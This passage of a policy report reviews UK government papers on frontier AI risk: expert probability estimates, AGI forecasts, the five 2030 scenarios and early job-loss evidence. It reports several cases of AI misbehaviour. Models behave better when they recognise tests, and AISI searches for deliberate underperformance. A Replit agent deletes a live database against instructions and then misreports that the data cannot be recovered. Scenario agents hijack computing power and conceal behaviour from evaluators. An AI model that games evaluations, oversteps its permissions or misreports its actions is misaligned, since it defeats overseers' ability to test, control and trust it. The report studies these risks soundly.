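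The fall in covert actions may be partly due to the training teaching o3 to behave well when it recognised a test. The model's written reasoning often included the thought that it was being tested. When the researchers made this thought more common, covert actions became rarer, and when they suppressed it, covert actions increased. The researchers could not rule out this explanation, and the same doubt applies to every reassuring evaluation result.

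AISI also checked its own test records for signs that models had deliberately underperformed. An automated monitor reviewed more than 2,700 transcripts and found no model that wrote about intending to underperform. In a few cases, a model recognised that it was being evaluated and acted differently. Some models could underperform convincingly when researchers told them to, and AISI's methods for detecting this became less accurate when it tried them on a larger model with a more complex task. The search result is somewhat reassuring, but the monitor would miss a model that left its intentions out of its written reasoning.

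### AI in AI research

No leading commercial model of 2025 rewrote its own parameters after release, so AI was not yet improving itself in the strict sense. But it was helping people build better AI, which DSIT had warned could leave less time to prepare for the risks.

METR measured the skill directly in *RE-Bench* (Wijk and colleagues, 2024), which gave AI agents and 61 human experts seven open-ended research problems in machine learning. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents produced and tested ideas very quickly but gained less from extra time than the experts did. This matters because real research projects last for months.

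The effect on real development was harder to measure. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, used Gemini models to propose changes to computer programs and kept those that worked best. It made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened the whole training by 1%. Speeding up one part of a process often has a small effect on the total. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI halved it, the research would still take three-quarters as long as before.

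In a 2025 survey, 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers estimated that Claude made them 50% more productive on average. These estimates may be too high, since the programmers in METR's trial earlier that year thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. At the end of 2025, the evidence best supported the view that AI sped up parts of AI research while people still chose the questions and judged the answers.

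### Laboratory findings and real events

All this evidence comes from tests, simulations and supervised use. No AI system was publicly known by the end of 2025 to have escaped its developer's control and kept running, or to have taken over something important that people could not recover.

Smaller failures occurred. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. It then told him, wrongly, that the data could not be recovered, but he restored it the same week with ordinary access to the system.

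More serious evidence came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems without authorisation during security tests. These incidents make it harder to dismiss the second route as purely theoretical, although people did not permanently lose control in either case.

Laboratory tests can overstate or understate the risk. An artificial scenario may provoke behaviour that would never occur in normal use, while a model that detects the test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Real-world incidents avoid both problems, but by the time there are enough of them to count, the systems are already in use.

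### What "highly unlikely" meant

In the most widely quoted passage on the subject, GO-Science wrote in its summary that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat, and that "many experts see this as highly unlikely".

The first statement is nearly impossible to refute, because nobody could prove in 2023, or can prove now, that a technology which did not yet exist would always be safe. The second reports what other people thought, although the press did not always treat it that way. City AM's *No10*, a news story published before Sunak's speech, attributed the view to "experts in the Government Office for Science", although the department had not given a view of its own.

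The scale at the back of the same paper defines "highly unlikely" as 10–20%. A minister who applied it would have read that many experts saw a 10–20% chance of extinction or societal collapse. That would have been the most alarming sentence in any of the papers, yet GO-Science introduced it with "however", as a reassurance. Geoffrey Hinton, one of GO-Science's contributors and among the most prominent people to warn about AI, told the BBC in December 2024 that he put the risk of human extinction within 30 years at 10–20%. GO-Science was contrasting these experts with people like Hinton, so it can hardly have meant that they agreed with him.

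In the body of the paper, many experts consider it a risk "with very low likelihood", which suggests a lower number. That phrase is not a yardstick term, but the closest one is "remote chance", or 0–5%. Someone seems to have changed the wording while shortening the text for the summary, perhaps without considering the scale.

One could still argue for applying the yardstick, because a government paper that prints a scale should use its words consistently, and readers can't be expected to guess which sentences are exempt. That justifies criticising the drafting, but it doesn't show what the experts believed. Readers could make a similar mistake with DSIT's paper, which reports that many experts consider loss of control "a real possibility". DSIT was surely using ordinary English, but the phrase is easy to confuse with the yardstick's "realistic possibility", which means 40–50%.

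Surveys give a better idea of expert opinion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 AI researchers, collected in the month the government published its papers. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a tournament in which AI experts debated with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

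| Outcome | Group | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent loss of power | AI researchers | 5% |
| The same, because people cannot control AI | AI researchers | 10% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | AI experts | 12% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | Superforecasters | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | AI experts | 3% |
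| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | 0.4% |

The researchers gave a higher median for the second outcome than for the first, although the second is only one way the first could happen. Different people answered the two questions, and the result suggests that the wording strongly influenced their answers. Researchers worried about AI may also have been more willing to respond. None of these outcomes exactly matches GO-Science's definition, which included the collapse of society. But most of the medians are below 10%, so "very low likelihood" describes them better than the yardstick's "highly unlikely".

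GO-Science did not say how many of its experts held each view, and it implied that the views conflicted more than they necessarily did. Hinton and Demis Hassabis, both contributors, had signed a statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability, and someone who put the risk at 2% could still sign it because a 2% chance of extinction is serious.

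### The dispute over present harms

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the Trades Union Congress (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). They called the summit "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks, and said AI was already harming people through dismissals by algorithm, unfair loan decisions, biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing.

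Several academics had made similar arguments earlier that year. *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, a Scientific American article by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, called existing harms such as wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography the real threat. Both government papers cited it. Lajoie and Sridhar, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, also opposed the focus on a rogue superintelligence. Both belong to Mila, the Montreal institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, one of DSIT's reviewers, so members of the same institute disagreed about this focus.

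Another reviewer, Arvind Narayanan, sided with the critics. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, accepted that recent advances might have made a rogue AI more likely, but objected to ranking this risk as a global priority. They thought that a global priority should be among the most important and urgent problems, and that history showed the greatest risks came from the people who control a technology.

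Apart from the complaint about attention, the letter's signatories were concerned about power. They objected that the companies building frontier AI were helping to write the rules for it. Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, made a related point inside the summit, warning ministers and executives that a handful of companies were becoming still more dominant (Kak, 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*). That dominance would remain a problem even if the existential risk were real, and arguably a worse one.

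The critics had some effect on the papers, or at least some of the drafters agreed with them. GO-Science wrote that concentrating on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient", and that reducing current harms was good preparation for some future ones. The signatories said much the same in their letter. DSIT put societal harms, including bias in recruitment and lending, before loss of control. But many of the systems named in the letter, such as credit scoring and facial recognition, were not frontier AI, so the summit would have mostly left them out even if nobody there had mentioned extinction.

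Defenders of the focus on extinction replied that some harms leave no chance to learn from mistakes, so preparation has to start before there is proof. They also denied that concern about one risk has to reduce concern about another. One direct response to Lazar and colleagues, on a forum for AI safety researchers, was titled *Yes, avoiding extinction from AI is an urgent priority*.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim that warnings of existential risk distract from AI's immediate harms in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. They became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which concerned them more throughout. This is good evidence about the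 public but weaker evidence about governments, because ministers have to divide a limited budget and limited parliamentary time between the two kinds of risk.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates both hiring and credit software and the most powerful general models. Britain had passed no comparable law on either by the end of 2025. Its Data (Use and Access) Act of that year relaxed the limits on fully automated decisions, though people kept the right to ask for human review. When ministers renamed AISI in February 2025, they said it would not focus on bias. The critics were right that present harms became a lower priority in British policy, but concern about existential risk was probably not the main cause, since the new priorities were crime, national security and economic growth.

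Both sides have since repeated their positions. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepted that extreme risks were possible but gave priority to more urgent harms. It based this partly on evidence that progress had recently slowed, which that year's measurements do not support. In May 2026, Bender told the BBC that companies' warnings about their own products distracted from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

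Efforts to address AI's current harms partly overlap with efforts to prevent a loss of control. An employee dismissed by an algorithm that no manager can explain is a small example of DSIT's first route to losing control, in which people hand over important decisions to AI, and a right to human review would help with both problems. The overlap is much smaller for the second route, in which AI systems actively reduce human control, because regulating hiring software would not reveal whether a model can copy itself or recognise when it is being tested.

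## Dates for artificial general intelligence

The sooner developers might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), the more urgently governments needed to prepare for a loss of control. In Annex A, one of the 2023 papers, the UK government reported that the experts GO-Science consulted gave dates from 2025 to 2070 for the first AGI, while some did not consider it possible. Several people at the leading laboratories thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years, or between 2028 and 2033.

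GO-Science compared these answers with surveys from 2011 to 2022, which put the date for a 50% chance of human-level AI between 2040 and 2068. In the discussion paper, which concentrated on the nearer future, DSIT noted that in some surveys the median researcher gave more than a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035. Some forecasts based on trends in computing costs and research produced a similar figure. DSIT added that "many, if not most" other researchers did not expect AI to match people's general abilities within twenty years.

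### Where the dates came from

The early end of the survey range, 2040, comes from a survey whose participants, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), included the 100 most-cited authors in AI, members of a Greek AI association, and people who had attended conferences on AGI. The conference-goers gave the earliest dates, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to attend a conference about it. The late end, 2068, comes from a 2018 survey, according to a review by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American organisation that studies forecasting.

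*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a late 2019 survey in which machine learning researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. Among a small group who had also answered an earlier survey, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant.

DSIT warned that people had often predicted AI breakthroughs that did not happen. But surveys have not always been too optimistic. In a 1973 survey, most respondents thought something like human-level AI was at least 50 years away, in 2023 or later.

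For the trend-based forecasts, DSIT cited Karnofsky's 2021 article *AI Timelines*, which summarised two methods. In the first, a forecaster estimates what it would cost to train a model as large as a human brain on the hardest tasks people do, then works out when somebody could afford it. This gave more than a 10% chance by 2036 and about 50% by 2055. The second method uses only how much time, how many researchers and how much computing power have gone into the effort so far without success. It gave 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

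DSIT accurately wrote that such forecasts "sometimes" exceed 10%. But Karnofsky was forecasting "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, which is not quite the same as AI that matches people. He also ran the foundation that had produced many of the underlying studies, and he agreed with critics that too few people, with backgrounds that were too similar, were discussing the subject.

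### The claim about "many, if not most" researchers

DSIT claimed that many or most other researchers did not expect human-level AI within twenty years and "do not agree that it is a concern". It cited two sources, but neither supports the claim about dates.

One source is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 327 language-processing researchers, about 5% of those eligible, conducted in May and June 2022. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues did not ask when AGI would arrive, and deliberately did not define it. The other source is a Scientific American opinion article by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*. Marcus thought human-level AI was "likely decades away" because AI systems were still unreliable and struggled with unusual situations. His article is evidence of his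 own view, but it doesn't include a count of how many other researchers agreed.

The survey contradicts the claim that most researchers were unconcerned about AGI. Of those who took a side, 58% agreed that AGI should be a significant priority for the field, and 57% thought recent work with large models was a significant step towards it. Also, 36% found it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The 42% who did not think AGI should be a priority might still count as "many".

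DSIT could have supported the claim about dates with surveys it had cited a few lines earlier. The combined forecast in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* put the chance of human-level AI at 50% by 2059, which suggests that most researchers did not expect it by 2043. In 2023, DSIT was therefore probably right about the dates, but it cited the wrong evidence and overstated how many researchers were unconcerned.

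### A range that includes "never"

GO-Science's range could be wrong only if AGI had arrived before the start of 2025, about 14 months after publication. Any later date would match at least one expert's answer or come close, and if nobody ever builds AGI, the experts who answered "never" will have been right. GO-Science did not say how many people gave each answer, so the range includes no probabilities to test against events.

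DSIT's "greater than 10%" has a similar weakness, because 11% and 90% both satisfy it. On the probability yardstick, 11% is "highly unlikely" and 90% is "highly likely".

GO-Science acknowledged in a note that its experts were not a representative sample, and said the range showed how uncertain they were. The range was useful to a minister who had heard only one side, because it showed that he could not safely assume either that AGI would arrive within ten years or that it wouldn't. But to decide how much to spend on preparing for it, he would also need to know whether the chance within ten years was closer to 2%, 20% or 60%, and the range is compatible with all three.

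### How the forecasts moved

Most forecasters now give earlier dates than they did before the papers came out, but they are not all forecasting the same event. The table shows the year by which each group gave its event a 50% chance of happening.

| Forecasters | Event | Before the papers | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey of researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2059 (2022) | 2042 (December 2024) |
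| Metaculus, easier question | One system passes a set of tests | 2028 (October 2022) | August 2028 (July 2026) |
| Metaculus, harder question | One system passes a more demanding set of tests | 2040 (October 2022) | October 2032 (July 2026) |
| FRI, experts | Different events in the two years | 2046 (October 2022) | 2050, if before 2100 (spring 2026) |
| FRI, superforecasters | Different events in the two years | 2060 (October 2022) | 2047, if before 2100 (spring 2026) |

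The AI Impacts surveys are the easiest to compare, because the organisation has kept the same definition since 2016. It asks when the technology will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a date of 2047 from the October 2023 survey. AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the date had moved to 2042. That was 18 years after the survey, so DSIT's twenty-year claim no longer matched the typical researcher's view.

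Only 10% of those invited replied to that survey. It probably also included too few people from the leading laboratories, which had been publishing less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

The same researchers gave a much later date, 2098, when AI Impacts asked when AI could fully automate every occupation. That is 56 years after their date for a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people, even though such a machine should be able to do every job. AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap, and someone planning for the labour market would draw opposite conclusions from the two dates. Both dates have moved earlier since 2023, when the one for occupations was 2116.

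Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to make them. Its easier question requires a single system to pass a modest version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person. The system must also do well on a school mathematics exam, answer language puzzles and learn an old video game. The harder question adds a longer Turing test, a programming test and the assembly of a model car. The forecast date for the harder question moved mostly before October 2023, and by then it was already in the early 2030s. The forecast year for the easier question is the same as it was in 2022, so the expected wait has fallen from about six years to two. The waits also depend on somebody running all the tests on one system, which developers have little reason to do.

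The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) figures need the most care because its two surveys asked different questions. In its 2022 tournament, forecasters predicted when a system would first pass four tests much like those in Metaculus's harder question, but without the model car. In 2026, members of FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

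This is far more demanding than the 2022 tests, so the experts' move from 2046 to 2050 does not mean they had become more doubtful. FRI asked in both 2025 and 2026 how much AI would change society by 2040, and experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates.

The 2026 dates also apply only if the panel agrees that AGI exists before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough overall chance of 40% by 2050, rising to 50% only in the late 2050s.

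Small changes in a question's wording can affect forecasts more than several years of progress in AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2050 that AGI existed. Shortly afterwards, FRI asked a larger group of superforecasters about AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the economy to the same extent, and they gave it only a 13% chance by 2070.

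In 2025, FRI itself misdescribed a forecast. It had asked what share of panellists would choose a "rapid" scenario as the closest match for AI in 2030, and the average expert answered 23%. FRI first reported this as a 23% probability of the scenario. But an expert would give the same answer whether they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" or saw a 23% chance that everyone would and otherwise expected no one to. FRI corrected the description after commenters on its *Introducing LEAP* pointed this out.

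*Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of five groups of experts, found that every group had moved its dates earlier and that none seemed especially reliable. That shared shift is some evidence that AGI is closer than people thought in 2022, but less than it appears to be, because all the groups were reacting to the same new models.

### Forecasters with something to sell

One of GO-Science's three reasons for caution about AGI was that many of the experts who thought it was imminent had a commercial interest in it. AI companies need investors and users, and both are easier to attract if people believe the technology is about to become much more powerful. GO-Science judged these incentives "highly likely" to influence what people in the industry said in public and in private. Nobody can score that judgement without knowing what those people would have said if they had nothing to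 gain.

Company leaders give earlier dates than most independent experts. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of laboratory leaders' warnings about superintelligence. The Economist, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suspected that some of the grandest claims were made "with at least one eye on marketing".

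The gap does not show which group is wrong. The independent forecasters were often too cautious on questions that have since been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that superforecasters in its tournament had given AI's gold-medal result at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad a 2.3% chance and experts had given it 8.6%. In spring 2026 the panel's median expert expected the best model's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

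These forecasts were about tests, and a company can correctly predict next year's test scores but still exaggerate how soon AI will do most people's jobs. People inside the companies may also know more about the next generation of models, as GO-Science recognised. They don't all agree, however. Yann LeCun, for example, argued while at Meta that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence.

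GO-Science was right to warn readers about the incentives, but readers can't work out how much to discount a forecast just from knowing that the forecaster has an incentive to exaggerate. Each forecaster's record on questions with short deadlines is a better test, and so far independent experts' record on these questions gives them little reason for confidence in their own later dates for artificial general intelligence.

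### Disputes over whether AGI had arrived

GO-Science also thought people were "likely" to dispute whether any future system counted as AGI, because experts defined the term differently. This happened in April 2025, when the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that OpenAI's o3 was AGI and many researchers disagreed. That October, Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed a definition based on the abilities of a well-educated adult, divided into ten areas. They scored GPT-5 at 57%, with no credit for storing long-term memories.

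The dispute also had financial consequences. OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft included terms that would change once OpenAI had built AGI. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had done so. This suggests that they did not expect it to be obvious whether a system was AGI.

Researchers still disagreed in 2026. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 of them and defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news article, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it was impossible. The sample was small, and the researchers may not have been typical.

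Their answers also show that people use the term "AGI" loosely. About 23 of the 103 said AGI already existed, but only about 20 said current methods were enough to build it, so at least a few must have thought it existed without being sure that current methods were enough. More than half thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. In 2023, some of GO-Science's own experts had held this view, while others thought developers could build AGI with more computing power and data.

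GO-Science defined artificial general intelligence as human-level performance across "most cognitive tasks", without specifying whether "human-level" meant an average person or an expert, or how to count tasks. At the end of 2025, the best models arguably met this definition if compared with an average person on written questions, but arguably did not if learning and memory were given more weight. They did not yet meet DSIT's stricter standard of doing most economically valuable tasks better than experts.

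Graded as a forecast, "likely" scores 0.1225. It was an easy forecast, since experts were already arguing about definitions in 2023. It still matters in practice because a government that waits for experts to agree that AGI has arrived may not act until years after the effects have begun.

### Capabilities instead of AGI

GO-Science's last argument was that focusing on AGI "may not be productive", because the danger from a model depends on what it can do and how people use it. A model that greatly surpassed people at some tasks but lagged behind at others could be dangerous, even though few people would call it AGI.

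The record to the end of 2025 mostly supports this. The hackers in the GTG-1002 campaign needed a model that was good at computer intrusion, and its other abilities made no difference to their victims. Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their safeguards because of specific abilities in biology. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term", although his company's stated mission was to build it. FRI had designed its panel around narrower questions, such as when self-driving cars would account for a fifth of American ride-hailing trips, though it added the AGI question in 2026.

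The argument is weaker where the effect depends on how many things AI can do. Translators replaced by AI can look for other work, but they may find little in offices if AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly all office work within a few years. A government could test translation, programming and accounting separately and still miss this problem, because it comes from losing all of them at once. Breadth also matters for a loss of control, since people can more easily stop relying on a system that does one job than on one that does most jobs.

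Governments can prepare for artificial general intelligence without arguing about its definition. They can set dates and thresholds for several broad abilities, such as doing a month of office work unsupervised, and plan for the possibility that AI reaches many of them together.

### What British officials planned for

The main British statements on AI policy after 2023 were consistent with GO-Science's advice. Sunak had mentioned superintelligence when he presented the papers, but the new Labour government used more modest language in the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, promising to seek legislation for developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". That wording did not require the government to decide what counts as AGI. Ministers had not introduced such a law by the end of 2025.

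Britain also commissioned an international report on AI safety, which Bengio chaired and a team at AISI supported. The report did not represent the government's views. Its January 2025 edition described slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress as all possible in the coming years. GO-Science had told ministers much the same in 2023, and neither document gave probabilities.

Ministers made firmer plans for the economy. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of 13 January 2025 suggested that AI could be the government's "single biggest lever" for its goals if progress continued at the same pace. It recommended expanding public computing power for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030, an investment that would benefit Britain even if AGI never arrived.

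Security officials came closer to planning for something like AGI. On 16 October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, spoke about future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. He said it would be "reckless to ignore" AI's potential to cause harm, but did not predict when such systems would exist.

In these statements, AGI remained one possibility among several, as it had been in GO-Science's five scenarios for 2030. The government was preparing for more capable models but had not tied its plans to a date for AGI.

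Some of the people closest to the subject were much more worried than the official language suggests. Geoffrey Irving joined AISI as its research director in 2024. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, a personal essay published in Time magazine on 3 October 2026, he put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

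## The five scenarios for 2030

Officials could not tell from the experts' dates for AGI whether to plan for rapid or slow change, so GO-Science gave them five scenarios for 2030 to plan with. Officials can imagine putting a proposed policy into practice in each scenario and look for where it fails. The full report, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), calls this stress-testing. The report also suggests starting from a future the government wants and working backwards to the steps that would lead there.

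### How GO-Science built the scenarios

GO-Science began with 27 questions that were important to the future of AI and hard to answer, such as whether models would improve themselves. It grouped them into five "critical uncertainties" and described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each.

| Uncertainty | One extreme in 2030 | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Gradual progress; systems respond to requests under human oversight | An early AGI that sets its own goals and can act in the physical world |
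| Ownership, constraints and access | Large companies control models that need a lot of compute; chips and data are scarce | Start-ups and open-source developers build models that need less compute; chips and data are plentiful |
| Safety | Safeguards fall behind and models are hard to interpret | Safeguards keep pace and people can interpret the models |
| Level and distribution of use | Low use and negative public opinion | High use and positive public opinion |
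| Geopolitical context | Rivalry, conflict and disrupted supply chains | Shared resources and compatible regulations |

Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. GO-Science reduced the number with general morphological analysis, a method that the astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s for problems with many variables that are hard to measure. An analyst lists the possible states of each variable, identifies pairs of states that could not exist together, and discards every combination that contains such a pair.

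Ruling out incompatible pairs of values saves a lot of work, because one such pair eliminates eight of the 32 combinations (the other three variables have two possible values each, giving 2³ combinations). Rejecting four well-chosen pairs can leave 13, the number on GO-Science's shortlist. Experts then voted on the shortlist to help choose five that were varied and interesting, and GO-Science wrote a full story for each.

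The UK government credited several departments and more than 30 experts from industry and academia with contributing to the scenarios. The full report's figure of over 70 also includes officials and people who reviewed drafts.

Three of the uncertainties (capability, access and international cooperation) are enough to show how the method works. The experts thought countries would struggle to cooperate if access to AI was uncontrolled, and that highly capable systems could start an arms race. They meant these as tendencies, but suppose an analyst treats them as strict rules, so that high cooperation is incompatible with either open access or high capability.

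| Capability | Access | Cooperation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Controlled | Low | Keep |
| Low | Controlled | High | Keep |
| Low | Open | Low | Keep |
| Low | Open | High | Discard: open access |
| High | Controlled | Low | Keep |
| High | Controlled | High | Discard: high capability |
| High | Open | Low | Keep |
| High | Open | High | Discard: both reasons |

Five of the eight combinations remain. But if the analyst is wrong about the arms race, one of the discarded combinations could easily happen, and nobody will have planned for it.

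The choice of extremes can also leave out a possible future. At the open end of the access scale, GO-Science combined freely available models with small developers, low investment and low compute needs. A rich company that gives away an expensive model, as Meta was already doing in 2023, fits neither end. The scale for use has a similar problem, since people can use AI a great deal and still dislike it.

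### No new policies and no happy endings

GO-Science left new British government interventions out of the scenarios because it is hard to test a policy in a scenario that already includes one. This makes the later years less believable. In one scenario, organised crime that uses AI causes social unrest by 2030, yet the government has apparently introduced no new interventions in seven years. GO-Science called it "implausible" that the government would do nothing before 2030. Each official using the scenarios also has to guess how companies or criminals would respond to a policy, because the scenarios can't show this.

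It also left out mostly benign futures, since most of the experts thought managing the risks fully would require government action. All five scenarios therefore contain serious problems for a government to fix, which makes intervention look useful in every test. An official can't use them to test whether a new rule would be a pointless burden if AI turned out to be safe and helpful. The full report does describe a positive future, with personal tutoring, less paperwork in hospitals and faster drug design, but only as a list of benefits, not as a sixth scenario.

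GO-Science also commissioned a research company, Thinks, to discuss the scenarios with members of the public. The participants cared more about safety than capability, and found the opportunities harder to grasp than the risks. This may reflect how people generally feel about AI, but the participants had just read five scenarios about its problems, which may have influenced their views.

### The five stories

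**Unpredictable advanced AI.** In the mid-2020s models improve steadily, people still supervise them, and AI helps most workers with their jobs rather than replacing them. Disrupted chip supplies slow the large laboratories. Several well-known developers, worried about the power of a few companies, leave the laboratories to join open-source projects. In the late 2020s, open-source developers combine existing AI systems and software tools into highly autonomous agents and release them with few safeguards. Some agents hijack other people's data and computing power to finish their tasks. The large laboratories work quickly to catch up, but criminals already have the agents. By 2030 cyber-attacks on public services are far more severe and terrorist groups are trying to develop biological weapons, while scientists are using the same tools to make rapid discoveries.

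**AI disrupts the workforce.** Technology companies spend the mid-2020s competing to adapt their models to particular jobs. Shortages of data and data-centre space push them towards narrower systems, which need less computing power. Robots and self-driving vehicles also improve, and the data they collect improves them further. By 2030 AI is replacing workers in fields such as IT, accounting and transport. The systems usually do what their operators expect, so the public is angry about unemployment and poverty rather than accidents.

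**AI "Wild West".** Progress is only moderate, but anyone can clone a voice or make a convincing video. Large companies, start-ups and open-source developers in many countries offer many different tools, and authoritarian states release some of the most advanced models. The authorities struggle with the amount of fraud, espionage and political interference. Programmers lose jobs to automation, although new digital businesses make up for some of the losses.

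**Advanced AI on a knife edge.** This scenario has the fastest progress in the mid-2020s, thanks to new model designs and more compute and data. Laboratories develop safety measures at the same time, businesses adopt AI widely, and governments say they want to work together. Shortly before 2030, a company launches a service it calls AGI. The system passes the agreed checks, but its evaluators suspect that it recognises tests and conceals some of its behaviour. Some employers have used the gains from AI to shorten the working week. Many people like their AI assistants and are only beginning to hear about the dangers.

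**AI disappoints.** Developers make little progress beyond the models of 2023. Their systems still make factual errors and struggle with complex reasoning and high-quality video. Many businesses lack the skills or well-organised data to use them, and investors move to fusion energy and quantum computing. Some companies stop telling customers that their products contain AI, in case it hurts sales. The slow pace gives safety researchers time to make several breakthroughs.

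GO-Science scored the scenarios from 1 (low) to 5 (high), with 5 for access meaning the most open.

| Uncertainty | Unpredictable advanced AI | AI disrupts the workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a knife edge | AI disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

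The experts thought high capability fitted best with controlled access, weak safety and low cooperation, but none of the five scenarios combines all four. Of the two scenarios with the highest capability, one has open access and the other has good safety. The experts also thought low capability fitted best with open access and weak safety, but "AI disappoints" has controlled access and good safety.

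These pairings were not entirely consistent, since the experts also matched controlled access with high cooperation. GO-Science also wanted scenarios that would stretch officials' thinking, so it had a reason to include less obvious futures. But its five scenarios included neither of the futures that its experts' answers most directly implied.

### Jobs for young workers

By the end of 2025, there was enough evidence to check part of the workforce scenario. Economists often start with "exposure", which measures how far the tasks in a job match what AI can do. In its 2026 scenarios, the Government Office for Science cites an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed, and about 70% in Britain. But a worker in an exposed job could either be replaced by AI or become more productive with it.

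The best-known evidence of job losses comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a paper that Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University published in August 2025. They used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, covering millions of workers up to July 2025. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and tracked employment in each age group from late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

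In the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 6%, while employment of people aged 35 to 49 rose by about 9%. Employment of young software developers fell further, to nearly 20% below its peak. These figures alone don't show that AI caused the declines, because companies that employ many young programmers may have had a bad few years for other reasons.

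The researchers therefore compared jobs within the same company, because a struggling company's less exposed staff should have suffered too. With this adjustment, employment of the youngest workers in the most exposed jobs still fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, and employment grew in some occupations where they used it for assistance. Pay hardly changed.

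One possible explanation is that new graduates mainly offer knowledge from books and courses, which language models also have, while experienced staff know things that nobody has written down.

Critics pointed out that the timing fits other explanations. American interest rates rose sharply from March 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a tax change that year made software development more expensive. Comparing jobs within a company does not fully rule these out, because a company that needs to save money may stop hiring junior programmers first. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues replied in part by excluding technology companies and computing jobs, and the pattern remained.

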